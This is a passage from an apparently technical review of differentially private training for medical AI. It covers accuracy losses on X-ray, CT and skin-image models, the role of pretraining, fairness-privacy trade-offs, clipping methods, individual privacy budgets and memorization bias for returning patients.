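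The X-ray result is also a poor measure of how much accuracy privacy protection takes away. The AUC had already fallen to 0.51 at an epsilon of about 174,000, which offers no meaningful protection. The noise on each parameter was only a tenth of the clipping limit, but DenseNet-121 has about seven million parameters, so the total noise in each update was about 265 times as large as the most any one X-ray could contribute. A smaller network or larger batches might have done much better.

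Suriyakumar and colleagues also estimated how much each training patient helped or harmed the prediction for each test patient in the logistic regression model that predicts death. Black training patients helped most with predictions for Black test patients when the model was trained without privacy, but white training patients helped most when it was trained privately. Clipping may explain this, because it makes a group's total influence on the model depend mostly on its size.

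This is a plausible mechanism, but the evidence for it is fragile. The private model had an AUC of only 0.60, so the researchers were measuring influence on poor predictions. The average influences under the strong guarantee were also the opposite of what the mechanism would suggest, with Black training patients slightly helpful to Black test patients and white patients slightly harmful, though both averages were tiny compared with the variation between patients.

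### Small losses in 2024

Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Private, fair and accurate*, used 193,311 chest X-rays from the university hospital in Aachen, on which radiologists had marked eight findings. They pretrained a small network of 4.9 million parameters on 210,652 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection. The average diagnostic AUC was 0.897 without privacy protection, 0.874 at $\varepsilon=7.89$ and 0.831 at $\varepsilon=0.29$, a much stronger guarantee than any in the 2020 study.

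They also trained a model to detect pancreatic cancer on CT scans from only 1,625 patients, with no pretraining. At $\varepsilon=8$, the private model's AUC was not significantly lower than the ordinary model's, and at $\varepsilon=1.06$ it was 0.956. Private training can therefore work with a small dataset and no pretraining. But this was a favourable case, because the ordinary model was almost perfect and more than half the patients had the cancer.

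Private training mostly did not widen the accuracy gaps between patients who differed in age, sex or other illnesses. Patients under 30 were the smallest age group in the X-ray collection but had the most accurate diagnoses, and their advantage grew as the privacy guarantee got stronger. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that younger patients cooperate more easily during the X-ray, which gives clearer images. On the CT scans, private training disadvantaged some age groups at an epsilon of about 1 or below.

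The researchers report that the accuracy loss for each finding was unrelated to its number of examples, with a correlation of 0.06. Findings that the ordinary model already struggled with tended to lose more. The AUC fell by 0.016 for fluid around the right lung and by 0.038 for congestion. But with only eight findings, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7. None of the findings was rare either. Fluid around the lungs, pneumonia and partial lung collapse each appear in 13–14% of that hospital's X-rays.

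### Moving a model to another hospital

Hospitals often use models that somebody else trained. In *Preserving privacy in domain transfer of medical AI models* (2023), Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues trained models on each of five X-ray collections from Vietnam, the United States, Germany and Spain, and tested them on the other four. At an epsilon of about 1, the average AUC on each test collection was at most 0.02 lower than with ordinary training, and on three of the five it was the same to two decimal places.

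The data do not fully support the conclusion that private training leaves performance unchanged when a model moves between hospitals. Moving to a new hospital lowered the AUC by 0.07 on most collections and by 0.18 on the German one, whether or not training was private. That drop may have hidden a smaller one caused by private training. The private models were significantly worse at recognizing an enlarged heart (0.81 against 0.83), and for patients aged 70 or over in the Vietnamese collection the AUC differed by up to 0.04, though that comparison included only 149 test patients.

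### How much the network still has to learn

The best evidence on why the results differ comes from an experiment in which the networks differed only in their pretraining and one training setting. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the same type of network from five starting points, using the same five collections (591,884 X-rays in all), and tested five common labels. The table gives average AUCs, and its last column is for the sex or age group with the lowest AUC.

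| Starting point | No privacy | $\varepsilon\le1$ | Worst group, $\varepsilon\le1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 0.639 | 0.521 | 0.498 |
| Labelled everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.846 | 0.668 | 0.613 |
| 1.7 billion unlabelled web images (DINOv3) | 0.857 | 0.732 | 0.663 |
| 153,255 labelled chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.782 |
| The same X-rays, with private pretraining | 0.844 | 0.772 | 0.697 |

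Without privacy, pretraining on X-rays gave an AUC only 0.025 higher than pretraining on photographs. With private fine-tuning, the advantage was about 0.15.

One of the five collections is the NIH dataset that Suriyakumar and colleagues used, also with a network pretrained on ImageNet. In the 2026 experiment, AUC on that dataset fell from 0.761 to 0.592 for the network pretrained on ImageNet and from 0.794 to 0.737 for the one pretrained on X-rays. The two studies tested different findings, but the comparison suggests that pretraining on X-rays would have prevented much of the loss of accuracy in 2020.

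Dataset size matters most when the network still has a lot to learn. On the smallest dataset, 12,000 training X-rays from Vietnam, private training lowered the AUC from 0.885 to 0.594 after pretraining on ImageNet photographs, but only from 0.943 to 0.905 after pretraining on X-rays. The choice of epsilon mattered less than the pretraining data. Relaxing epsilon from 1 to 9 raised the average AUC from 0.668 to 0.726 for the network pretrained on ImageNet and from 0.821 to 0.830 for the one pretrained on X-rays.

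The choice of pretraining data also matters when a model is used at a new hospital. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained on four collections and tested on the fifth. At $\varepsilon\le1$, the average AUC was 0.765 after pretraining on X-rays and 0.629 after pretraining on photographs. Training without privacy protection reached 0.785 to 0.803 from any of the pretrained starting points, so privacy lowered the AUC, and by a large amount for the network pretrained on photographs.

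Pretraining helps because DP-SGD adds noise to every update, and a network that already recognizes most X-rays correctly needs only small changes, which take fewer updates. In the 2026 experiment, the network pretrained on X-rays reached its best performance after an average of about 19 passes through the data, compared with 39 for the network pretrained on ImageNet.

Pretraining can also loosen Feldman's limit on how often a private model can correctly label the only record of its kind, because it can make that label easier to predict. At $\varepsilon=1$, the limit disappears once the most likely label has a probability of about 0.37, given everything else the model has learned from.

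The 2026 results are less general than they look for two reasons. The network pretrained on X-rays had already learned to recognize the same five labels, and it kept the output layer that did so. In seven of the 100 private runs, the model performed best after the first pass, and all seven used networks pretrained on X-rays. Much of the accuracy therefore came from the Boston patients in the pretraining data. These networks were also trained with a lower learning rate, which may account for some of their advantage.

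Ordinary pretraining also leaves the patients in its data unprotected. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore pretrained on the same X-rays with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=7.93$. After private fine-tuning, the AUC was about 0.05 lower than with ordinary pretraining. When fine-tuning used $\varepsilon\le1$, it was still higher than when starting from DINOv3, which was not trained on patients' images. All these guarantees apply to single X-rays, and a patient may have several.

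Like pretraining, fixed, hand-designed image filters can leave less for private training to learn. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the output of such filters. With no pretraining, it reached an AUC of 0.782 at $\varepsilon=1$ on CheXpert, one of the two American collections. The randomly initialized network in the 2026 experiment by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues reached only 0.529 on the same collection, though the two teams tested for different medical findings.

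### Private fine-tuning of foundation models

Developers increasingly start from a foundation model and fine-tune only a small part of it. This limits the total noise because DP-SGD adds noise only to the parameters it trains. When the network was pretrained on X-rays, LoRA, one such method, recovered about half of the accuracy lost to private training. On CheXpert, the AUC was 0.835 without privacy, 0.780 when private training updated every parameter and 0.810 with private LoRA. Parampottupadam and colleagues had found that private LoRA also greatly reduced leakage, so for common findings the method looks promising for both accuracy and privacy.

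LoRA helped the ImageNet network even more, by 0.10 on average, but that network still did worse than the X-ray network did when all its parameters were updated. The randomly initialized network still performed close to chance. Fine-tuning fewer parameters works only if the frozen ones already contain useful information about the disease.

Mokhtari and colleagues tested a model pretrained on two billion captioned web images. Without further training, it classified everyday photographs in CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. When it graded diabetic eye damage from photographs of the retina, its AUC was 0.507, no better than guessing. Diabetic eye disease is common, so large public image collections may be even less useful for rare conditions.

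They then froze the model and trained a small network on top. The AUC on the retinal images was 0.655 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 0.734 without privacy, an apparent loss of about 0.08. But they also cite a non-private model that reaches 0.951. The reported loss depends heavily on which non-private model the researchers use for comparison, and a weak one can make the loss look small.

A privacy guarantee for fine-tuning also covers only the parameters that the fine-tuning changed. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes private fine-tuning at $\varepsilon=2$ for a model that links chest X-rays to radiology reports. The fine-tuning trains two output layers with 263,424 parameters and freezes the rest, and the paper states that the guarantee applies only to those two layers. If a patient's X-ray was also in the data used to train the frozen parts,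 the guarantee does not limit what those parts reveal about it.

### Why equal accuracy by age and sex can hide a rare disease

Suriyakumar and colleagues found little change in four standard measures of fairness, although private training had severely reduced the accuracy of several of their models. They suggest that the general loss of accuracy hid any differences between groups. The 2026 results show how this can happen. At $\varepsilon\le1$, the randomly initialized network had the narrowest gap between the best and worst age groups, at 0.036, because it was close to guessing for everyone. The network pretrained on X-rays had a gap of 0.044, but its AUC for the worst group was 0.782, compared with 0.498 for the randomly initialized network. A small gap is therefore a good result only if accuracy for the worst group is also good.

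Even a good result for the worst age group does not show that a model works for rare diseases. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and 25 people of each sex have a rare disease. The ordinary model detects 20 of the 25 in each group, and the private model detects none. Accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points for each sex, and the gap between men and women doesn't change.

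No published clinical study appears to have measured how private training affects the detection of a rare disease. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, reviewed 74 studies and found that most reported no subgroup results. In the reviewed studies, privately trained models usually performed close to ordinary models at $\varepsilon$ of about 5 to 10, with larger losses for skin images, tissue samples and speech. In one study of skin images, accuracy fell from 69.1% to 61.2% at $\varepsilon=10$ and to 43% at $\varepsilon=3$.

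Skin images come closest to testing rare conditions, because a few types of lesion make up most of the pictures. In *Steps Adaptive Decay DPSGD*, Huang and Xie (2025) tried to reduce the harm that clipping does to the rarer types in HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 skin images. Their method starts with a higher clipping limit and uses more of the privacy budget early in training, then reduces the limit and the noise. At $\varepsilon=3$, it was 2.15 percentage points more accurate than another adaptive method.

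That figure is overall accuracy, so it doesn't show that detection of the rarer lesions improved. The test also used $\delta=10^{-3}$, ten times the limit Mohammadi and colleagues recommend, which is one divided by the number of records.

*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports a better result on a smaller version of these images, with overall accuracy at $\varepsilon=1$ within 5% of the ordinary model's. But about two thirds of the images show ordinary moles, so a model that always answered "mole" would be right about 67% of the time while missing every rare cancer.

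*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) concludes from theory that DP-SGD increases the error more on long-tailed data than on the data as a whole. It also finds that adding more atypical data stops improving accuracy under DP-SGD. If this holds for medical models, adding more one-off cases to a dataset would not by itself make a private model better at recognizing them.

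### What a test on rare diseases would need

A direct test would run a private and an ordinary model on the same patients with a rare disease and compare how many cases each detects. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d}+0.84\sqrt{d-\Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the drop in the share of cases detected and $d$ is the share of cases that exactly one of the two models detects. The table assumes that $d$ is 20%. Its last two columns show how many X-rays researchers would have to collect to find that many cases, either for a finding as common as hernia in the NIH collection or for a much rarer one.

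| Drop in cases detected | Test cases needed | X-rays needed if 0.27% show it | X-rays needed if 0.01% show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 68 | 25,000 | 680,000 |
| 10 points | 155 | 57,000 | 1.6 million |
| 5 points | 630 | 230,000 | 6.3 million |

The NIH collection's official test set has 25,596 X-rays, of which about 69 would show a hernia at a rate of 0.27%. That could be enough to detect a 15-point drop but probably not a 5-point one. Several X-rays of one patient also provide less information than the same number from different patients, so more hernia X-rays are needed than a simple count suggests.

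Researchers could avoid collecting millions of scans by taking cases from disease registries. They would then need comparison patients from the same hospitals, because a model might otherwise recognize the hospital instead of the disease.

A cheaper option is to make a common finding artificially rare. Researchers could remove nearly all the X-rays showing partial lung collapse from both the pretraining data and the private training data, then test on the German collection, whose test set should include more than 5,000 cases. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment, private training lowered accuracy on a digit by 20 points with 500 images of it and failed completely with 50, so the number of cases left in the training data should range from 50 or fewer to at least 500. Private training is random, so each setting would also need several runs. The result would only approximate the effect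 on a rare disease, which may resemble the rest of the data less than partial lung collapse does.

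## Combining fairness methods with private training

A developer whose private model works poorly for a small group might add a fairness method, which brings the error rates of different groups closer together. Some of these methods make the small group's members easier to detect in the training data, and others close the gap by making the model worse for everybody else. Researchers have also changed the clipping step in DP-SGD, which avoids part of the conflict between fairness and privacy, but not for patients whose records resemble nobody else's.

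### How equal error rates can expose a small group

Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested a common fairness rule called equalized odds, which requires a model to have the same error rate in every group for people with the same true label. For example, it must miss sick women as often as sick men. They generated 2,500 artificial records, 20% of them from a minority group. Only one in ten of the minority records had the negative label, which left about 25 such records in each training set. They trained neural networks with and without a constraint that error rates on the training data could differ between groups by at most 0.001.

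| Result for the smallest subgroup | No constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training records | 47.8% | 81.2% |
| Accuracy on new records | 41.6% | 53.8% |
| Accuracy of the membership attack | 60.7% | 68.3% |

Accuracy rose by 33 points on the training records but only 12 points on new ones, so most of the apparent improvement was memorization. The constraint depends only on training errors, so a network can satisfy it by memorizing 25 answers. Attack accuracy rose from 63% to 93% for one record but stayed about the same for the larger subgroups.

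These attack figures overstate the risk because Chang and Shokri gave the attack the best cut-off for each subgroup, knowing who the members were. If they chose it separately for each model, the attack would score about 59% by chance on a subgroup with 25 members and 25 non-members, and 52–53% on the larger subgroups. It scored almost exactly that on the unconstrained networks, so on average they may have exposed hardly anyone. The rise to 68.3% is too large for chance to explain.

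The constraint did worse in a test on law students' records. The subgroup with the lowest accuracy supplied 2.7% of the data. With decision trees, which classify people through a series of simple questions, the constraint raised this subgroup's accuracy on new records by only one point, from 10.8% to 11.8%, while attack accuracy rose from 71.1% to 81.8%. The added privacy risk also depended on the size of the tree. With at most five levels of questions, attack accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 58.3%, but with 15 levels it rose from 87.4% to 95.5%.

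Chang and Shokri also tried post-processing, which changes a trained model's answers without changing the model itself. This reduced attack accuracy on the smallest artificial subgroup from 63.9% to 55%, but barely improved predictions for that subgroup. The method achieved equality mainly by cutting accuracy on the training records of a larger subgroup from 85.6% to 48.4%.

### Five fairness methods compared

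*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) tested more methods on ten versions of six real datasets and on artificial data like Chang and Shokri's. The models were decision trees, neural networks and random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees.

| Method | What it changes | Effect on exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Gives some training records more weight | Small reductions for decision trees and neural networks |
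| Synthetic data | Adds artificial records to balance outcomes between groups | Small reductions on some datasets, increases for some neural networks |
| Disparate impact remover | Alters features so that they say less about a person's group | Sometimes higher, sometimes lower |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | Trains under a fairness constraint | Largest reductions for random forests, poor results for the other models |
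| Calibrated equalized odds | Changes the finished model's answers | Close to guessing, with unpredictable losses of accuracy |

Chang and Shokri used exponentiated gradient reduction to impose their fairness constraint. This method can raise privacy risk in one kind of model and lower it in another, and their result does not hold for fairness methods in general.

The methods that act before or during training kept overall accuracy within 1 to 3 points of the original, but accuracy for individual subgroups changed by up to 33 points. Calibrated equalized odds had especially erratic effects. On COMPAS, a collection of US criminal records used to predict re-offending, it raised a decision tree's accuracy from 69% to 98% for non-white people with the unfavourable outcome and lowered it from 60% to 35% for those with the favourable outcome.

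Whatever the method, the smallest subgroups remained the most exposed. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this with an approximation in which the trace a record leaves in the model is proportional to $1/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the number of training records in its group, so halving the group doubles the trace. The approximation assumes that groups are different enough for each to shape its own part of the model. If so, doubling the weight of every record in a group leaves the trace unchanged, because each record's extra influence is offset by that of the others in the group. This may be why reweighing had only small effects.

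Two features of the audit limit what it shows about individuals. For some of its attacks, the cut-off is the one that gives the best result, which again inflates the measured risk for small subgroups by chance. Its version of LiRA fits its curves to a whole subgroup instead of to each record, so it can miss an outlier inside a subgroup that looks safe.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy for All*, had more success with reweighing when they used it to reduce gaps in exposure instead of accuracy. They studied decision trees on four datasets, including hospital discharge records from Texas. Differential privacy changed the gap in exposure between racial and gender groups unpredictably and did not remove it. Their method, FairPick, reweighs the data until the groups' distributions differ by less than a chosen amount, and it narrowed the gap both with and without differential privacy.

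### Accuracy after adding differential privacy

Suleymanov and colleagues then trained the same kinds of forests and neural networks with differential privacy. Attacks on most subgroups did about as well as guessing, whichever fairness method was used, but the losses in model accuracy were very uneven. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from replacing ordinary random forests with private ones at $\varepsilon=3$ on COMPAS.

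| Subgroup | No fairness method | Exponentiated gradient reduction |
|---|---|---|
| White, unfavourable outcome | +9.7 | +24.3 |
| Non-white, unfavourable outcome | +11.2 | +24.0 |
| White, favourable outcome | −29.1 | −48.7 |
| Non-white, favourable outcome | −32.4 | −56.2 |

With exponentiated gradient reduction, accuracy fell below 5% for both subgroups with the favourable outcome. Suleymanov and colleagues describe the subgroups that lost the most accuracy as privileged, but by their own definitions only the white subgroup is. The losses were tied much more closely to outcome than to race, most likely because the private forest predicted the unfavourable outcome for nearly everyone.

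A neural network trained with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=8$ had a similar result on a US health care survey. Its accuracy for people with the favourable outcome fell by 27 points in one racial group and 49 in the other, to below 5% in both. On the artificial data, however, the smallest subgroup lost the most accuracy. At $\varepsilon=3$, the private forest's accuracy for that subgroup fell by 26 points, to below 5%, while its accuracy for the other subgroups changed by at most about 4 points.

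Standard fairness measures mostly improved after private training, because the gaps narrowed as predictions got worse, as they had in the chest X-ray tests.

Adding a fairness method can also weaken the privacy guarantee. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* warns that developers cannot simply combine oversampling or extra weights with DP-SGD. If a rare record gets a weight of 5 before clipping, clipping removes most of the effect. If the weight is applied after clipping, the record can move the update by five times the clipping limit, and the noise has to be five times larger to hide it. Methods that compute weights or new features from patients' data also reveal a little about those data, and methods that train a model repeatedly use up privacy budget each time. Suleymanov and colleagues adjusted the data before private training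 began, so their epsilons probably do not cover everything revealed by the adjustment and training together.

### A clipping limit for each group

The same 2020 paper proposes a method, DPSGD-F, that builds the correction into clipping. Instead of one limit for everybody, DPSGD-F gives each group its own and recalculates it for every batch:

1. For each group $k$, count how many gradients in the batch are longer than a base limit $C_0$ and how many are not. Add noise to these counts.
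2. Use the noisy counts to set the group's limit:

$$C_k=C_0\left(1+\frac{m_k/b_k}{m/b}\right)$$

3. Clip each gradient to its group's limit, add up the results, and add noise in proportion to the largest limit.

Here $m_k/b_k$ is the share of group $k$'s gradients that exceed the base limit, and $m/b$ is that share for the whole batch. If 20% of the batch's gradients exceed the base limit but 60% of one group's do, that group's limit is $4C_0$. A group whose share equals the batch's gets $2C_0$.

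Each training step now releases two noisy results, the counts and the gradient sum, and the privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss from both. Adding or removing one record changes one count by 1. Relative to how much one record can change each result, the researchers added ten times as much noise to the counts as to the gradient sum, so the counts accounted for only about 0.01 of epsilon. To stay within the same total epsilon, they trained for 19 fewer steps out of roughly 12,800.

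The official epsilon applies to the group with the largest limit, because the noise is just enough to hide that group's records. Groups with lower limits get stronger protection from the same noise. A group with half the largest limit has an epsilon of about half the official one.

The researchers tested DPSGD-F on the digit dataset with only 500 images of the digit 8, at $\varepsilon=6.55$. The table gives the accuracy loss compared with ordinary training, in percentage points.

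| Private training method | Digit 8 | Digit 2 | All digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, limit of 1 | 68.1 | 7.1 | 10.8 |
| DP-SGD, limit of 5 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Reweighing by group size | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| DPSGD-F, base limit of 1 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

The drop from 68.1 to 4.3 overstates the benefit of group limits. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov lost only 20 points on the 8s with nearly the same settings, so the baseline here was unusually poor. Raising the single limit to 5 recovered most of the loss without weakening privacy. DPSGD-F scored about 7 points higher on the 8s than the single limit of 5 did, and about half a point lower overall.

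Group size is not the only cause of long gradients, and DPSGD-F can adjust for the others. On a Dutch census sample of 30,000 men and 10,000 women, standard private training lowered accuracy by 24 points for women and 8.6 points for men. Reweighing by group size overcorrected, so women gained 2.5 points and men lost 14.2. With DPSGD-F, women lost 4.4 points and men 2.8.

The method is less reliable for very small groups. A batch of 256 digits contains two or three 8s, and with the published settings the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 8, so the estimated share of 8s with long gradients in any one batch is mostly noise. The limit for the 8s still tended to be higher than for the other digits, but a group of 20 patients in a large hospital dataset would get a nearly random limit.

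DPSGD-F also requires a group label for every training record. Many hospitals have no reliable data on race or language, and collecting it adds another sensitive field to protect. Group labels don't help an unusual patient in a well-served group. If patients were grouped by sex, a man with one lung would get the same clipping limit as every other man in the data.

### A floor under the clipping limit

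Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, avoid group labels by working only with the lengths of gradients. They start from adaptive clipping, in which one limit for everybody rises and falls with the gradients during training, and add a minimum value $C_{\text{LB}}$:

$$C_{t+1}=\max\left(C_{\text{LB}},\ C_t\, e^{\eta_C(\tilde b_t-\gamma)}\right)$$

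Here $C_t$ is the limit at step $t$, and $\tilde b_t$ is a noisy estimate of the share of gradients longer than 2.5 times that limit. The target share $\gamma$ is 0.5, and $\eta_C$, which sets how quickly the limit moves, is 0.2. The limit rises when more than half the gradients are that long and falls when fewer are.

Without the floor, the limit can keep shrinking, because the gradients of typical records get shorter as the network learns them. If only 10% of gradients stay above the threshold, the limit falls by about 8% per step and is roughly 3,000 times smaller after 100 steps. Training continues because the algorithm divides the clipped gradients by the limit. But nearly every gradient then has the same length, so a badly misclassified rare record influences the update no more than a common record that is almost right.

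The researchers illustrate this by estimating an average when 60% of the values are near 0 and 40% are near 1, so the right answer is 0.4. When the limit collapses, every value pulls the estimate towards itself with equal force, and the estimate ends up at 0, where most of the values are. With a floor on the limit, values farther from the estimate pull harder, and it stays close to 0.4.

The privacy accounting combines the noise on the gradients and on the count into a single value:

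$$\sigma_{\text{eff}}=\left(\sigma_{\text{grad}}^{-2}+\sigma_{\text{count}}^{-2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

Zhao and colleagues set $\sigma_{\text{count}}$ to ten times $\sigma_{\text{grad}}$. This makes $\sigma_{\text{eff}}$ about 0.995 times $\sigma_{\text{grad}}$, so counting requires only about 0.5% more noise for the same epsilon. Fixing the floor in advance uses no privacy budget, but trying several values on patients' data does. A fixed floor of 0.1 came close to the best results in all their tests, so a developer could skip the search.

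The tests used two image collections, a version of MNIST with few 8s and Fashion-MNIST, which has equal numbers of ten kinds of clothing that are easy to confuse. The floor raised accuracy on the worst-performing class by more than 10 points compared with adaptive clipping without a floor, by 7 compared with a method that rescales every gradient, and by 5 compared with a well-chosen constant limit. The last comparison matters most to a developer already using ordinary DP-SGD. The gains were clearest at moderate and weak privacy guarantees.

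All records keep the same official epsilon under this method. However, mislabelled records also have long gradients, so the floor preserves their influence too. Neither team tested its method on patient data. If each batch contains two or three cases of a rare disease, a better clipping limit makes them easier to distinguish from the noise but does not add more cases.

### Different privacy budgets for different people

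DPSGD-F gives groups different levels of protection as a side effect, but a developer can also do this deliberately. An individual privacy budget is a separate epsilon for each patient. For two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only by patient $i$'s record, the guarantee becomes

$$\Pr[A(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon_i}\Pr[A(D')\in O]+\delta$$

DP-SGD can give some patients stronger privacy, while adding the same noise for everyone, by clipping their gradients to a lower limit or drawing their records into fewer batches. When epsilon is small, it is roughly proportional to both the clipping limit and the sampling rate, so a record drawn into a quarter as many batches has about a quarter of the epsilon.

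A hospital could protect its outliers better by giving them a smaller privacy budget, for example $\varepsilon=1$ for them and $\varepsilon=4$ for everyone else. But the model would then learn least from the outliers' records, which it can't replace with similar ones. The hospital would also have to identify the outliers, and the privacy onion experiments showed that removing people from the data changes who the outliers are. A list of outliers computed from patients' records also reveals something about those patients, so it needs its own privacy accounting. Publishing the budgets would be worse, because a low epsilon next to someone's name would mark them as unusual.

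Feldman instead suggests accepting weaker protection for groups that need the accuracy. With ten equally likely labels, raising $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 2.3 removes Feldman's limit on how often a private model can correctly label the only record of its kind.

The added risk to the patient depends on what an attacker already suspects. If the attacker starts out thinking there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the patient's record was in the training data, moving from $\varepsilon=1$ to $\varepsilon=2.3$ raises the highest probability the attacker can reach from 0.27% to 1%, which many patients might accept. If an insurer already thinks the chance is 10%, the highest probability it can reach rises from 23% to 53%. The hospital can't know which case applies.

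Only the patients should be able to accept this risk. The hospital is poorly placed to decide for them because it gains from the accurate model and bears little of the harm. A patient organization can negotiate terms and explain the choice, but it can't consent for members who have told nobody about their illness. Individual choice is technically possible because one patient's guarantee does not depend on the privacy budgets that others choose. Patients who do not answer would need the stronger protection by default.

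Even when patients choose individually, someone with a very rare disease may feel obliged to accept weaker protection because no other record can help the next patient. The choice can also hint at a patient's diagnosis if people with that diagnosis accept weaker protection more often than others, so the hospital would have to keep the choice confidential.

Finding more patients is often better than weakening a patient's privacy guarantee. At $\varepsilon=1$, two more patients of the same kind do as much to remove Feldman's limit as weakening the first patient's guarantee to $\varepsilon=2.3$. Adding patients removes the limit without asking anyone to accept more risk, though it does not ensure that the model learns the condition.

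### What theory rules out

Two theoretical results limit how far better algorithms can resolve the conflict. In 2019, Cummings, Gupta and colleagues proved that no training procedure can have all of the following properties:

- pure differential privacy, which means that $\delta$ is zero
- exactly equal opportunity, which means that people with the positive label get the right answer at exactly the same rate in every group
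- better accuracy than a trivial model, such as one that gives everyone the same answer

Training with pure differential privacy cannot guarantee exact fairness if it can produce a model that gives different answers to different people. If training on one dataset can produce a certain model, training on any other dataset must have some chance of producing it too, because we can turn one dataset into the other by adding and removing records one at a time, and no single change can reduce the probability to zero. Any model that gives different answers to different people is unfair on some dataset, for instance one where it recognizes all the sick patients in one group and none in the other. Training on that dataset could still produce this model.

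The chance of that happening may be negligible. Replacing 1,000 records takes up to 2,000 changes, so at $\varepsilon=1$ the argument shows only that the probability is at least $e^{-2000}$ times its original value. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of perfect equality, but not a guarantee that the gap will be small with high probability. According to Nichani and colleagues, Cummings and colleagues also gave an algorithm that combines differential privacy with approximate fairness.

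Nichani and colleagues also cite a 2023 result by Mangold and colleagues that the difference in fairness between private and ordinary models shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training records. Ten times as many patients would reduce it to about a tenth. This is encouraging for common diseases, but much less so for a condition with 30 known cases.

Sanyal and colleagues (2022) found a more serious obstacle for rare conditions, because it also applies to approximate fairness. They showed that when privacy is strict and the data is imbalanced and long-tailed, with small groups made up of many rare kinds of examples, a private model can't be both accurate overall and fair to the small groups.

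Feldman's inequality shows how much accuracy the larger group could lose. Suppose that there are ten equally likely diagnoses, that every patient in a small group is the only one of their kind in the training data, and that $\varepsilon=1$. The model can correctly diagnose at most 27% of the small group. If it correctly diagnoses 95% of a larger group, a developer who allows a gap of at most 10 points between the groups would have to reduce the larger group's accuracy to 37%, which would not correct any diagnoses in the smaller one.

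## Wrong predictions for patients whose past records were memorized

A model can harm someone whose record it memorized even if nobody attacks the model. Hospitals often use a model on the same people who supplied its training data, and a returning patient's new record usually resembles the old one. A model that memorized the old record may therefore lean towards the old diagnosis. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) calls this memorization bias and describes a patient whose three old heart traces were normal and who returns with a heart attack. A model trained on those traces gives the heart attack a lower probability than an otherwise identical model trained without them, and may miss it.

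Medical models are often used on patients whose records they were trained on. Germany's national breast screening programme uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now screens. The EU's AI Act also requires training data to reflect the setting where a system will be used, and a hospital's own patients are an obvious source. Most people in a screening programme are healthy when they have their first images taken, so any bias towards the old diagnosis would make the model more likely to miss cancer in the few who later develop it. However, Knolle and colleagues did not test mammograms.

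### Why a new record resembles the old one

In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network to decide whether two chest X-rays show the same person. On pairs from patients it had not trained on, its AUC was 0.994. One version of the network recognized 97% of matching pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken twelve years apart. New abnormalities in the later X-ray hardly affected its success, because it relied mainly on anatomy such as the shape of the ribs and lungs.

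A diagnostic model can fit its training data better by recognizing individual people, even though it isn't instructed to. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* gives an example in which a model diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with the disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease here, so a model tested on a new person is right about half the time. If the training data include other measurements from the same four people, the model is always right, because it only has to recognize the person. If the slower healthy person then developed Parkinson's disease and still walked at about 0.4 metres per second, the model would continue to classify them as healthy.

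The same effect appears in real recordings. Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, tested a depression classifier on brain recordings from 63 people. The classifier looked more accurate when the training and test data included segments from the same people, which suggests that it was partly recognizing them. Researchers usually treat this overlap as a testing mistake, but it can also occur after a model is deployed, whenever patients from its training data return.

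### Testing models on returning patients

Knolle and colleagues used four datasets that follow patients over time. The first three come from one Boston hospital and the fourth from another. The last column gives each model's average diagnostic AUC on patients outside its training data.

| Dataset | Records | Patients | Model | Diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-ECG | 799,981 heart traces | 161,332 | Transformer, 14 million parameters | 0.935 |
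| MIMIC-CXR | 357,522 chest X-rays | 61,868 | Image network, 7 million parameters | 0.797 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency records | 201,213 | Random forest of 100 trees | 0.834 |
| HEEDB | 10,457,413 heart traces | 1,802,104 | Transformer, 14 million parameters | 0.954 |

They split each returning patient's history into older records for training and later ones only for testing. They chose the split so that the later records contained at least one new condition (two for HEEDB, where possible). As in their earlier audit, they then trained 200 models for each dataset, each on a random half of the patients, so that 100 models were trained with any given patient's older records and 100 without them.

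For each later record, the researchers compared the predictions of the two sets of models using the energy distance:

$$\mathcal{E}=2\,\overline{\|u-v\|}-\overline{\|u-u'\|}-\overline{\|v-v'\|}$$

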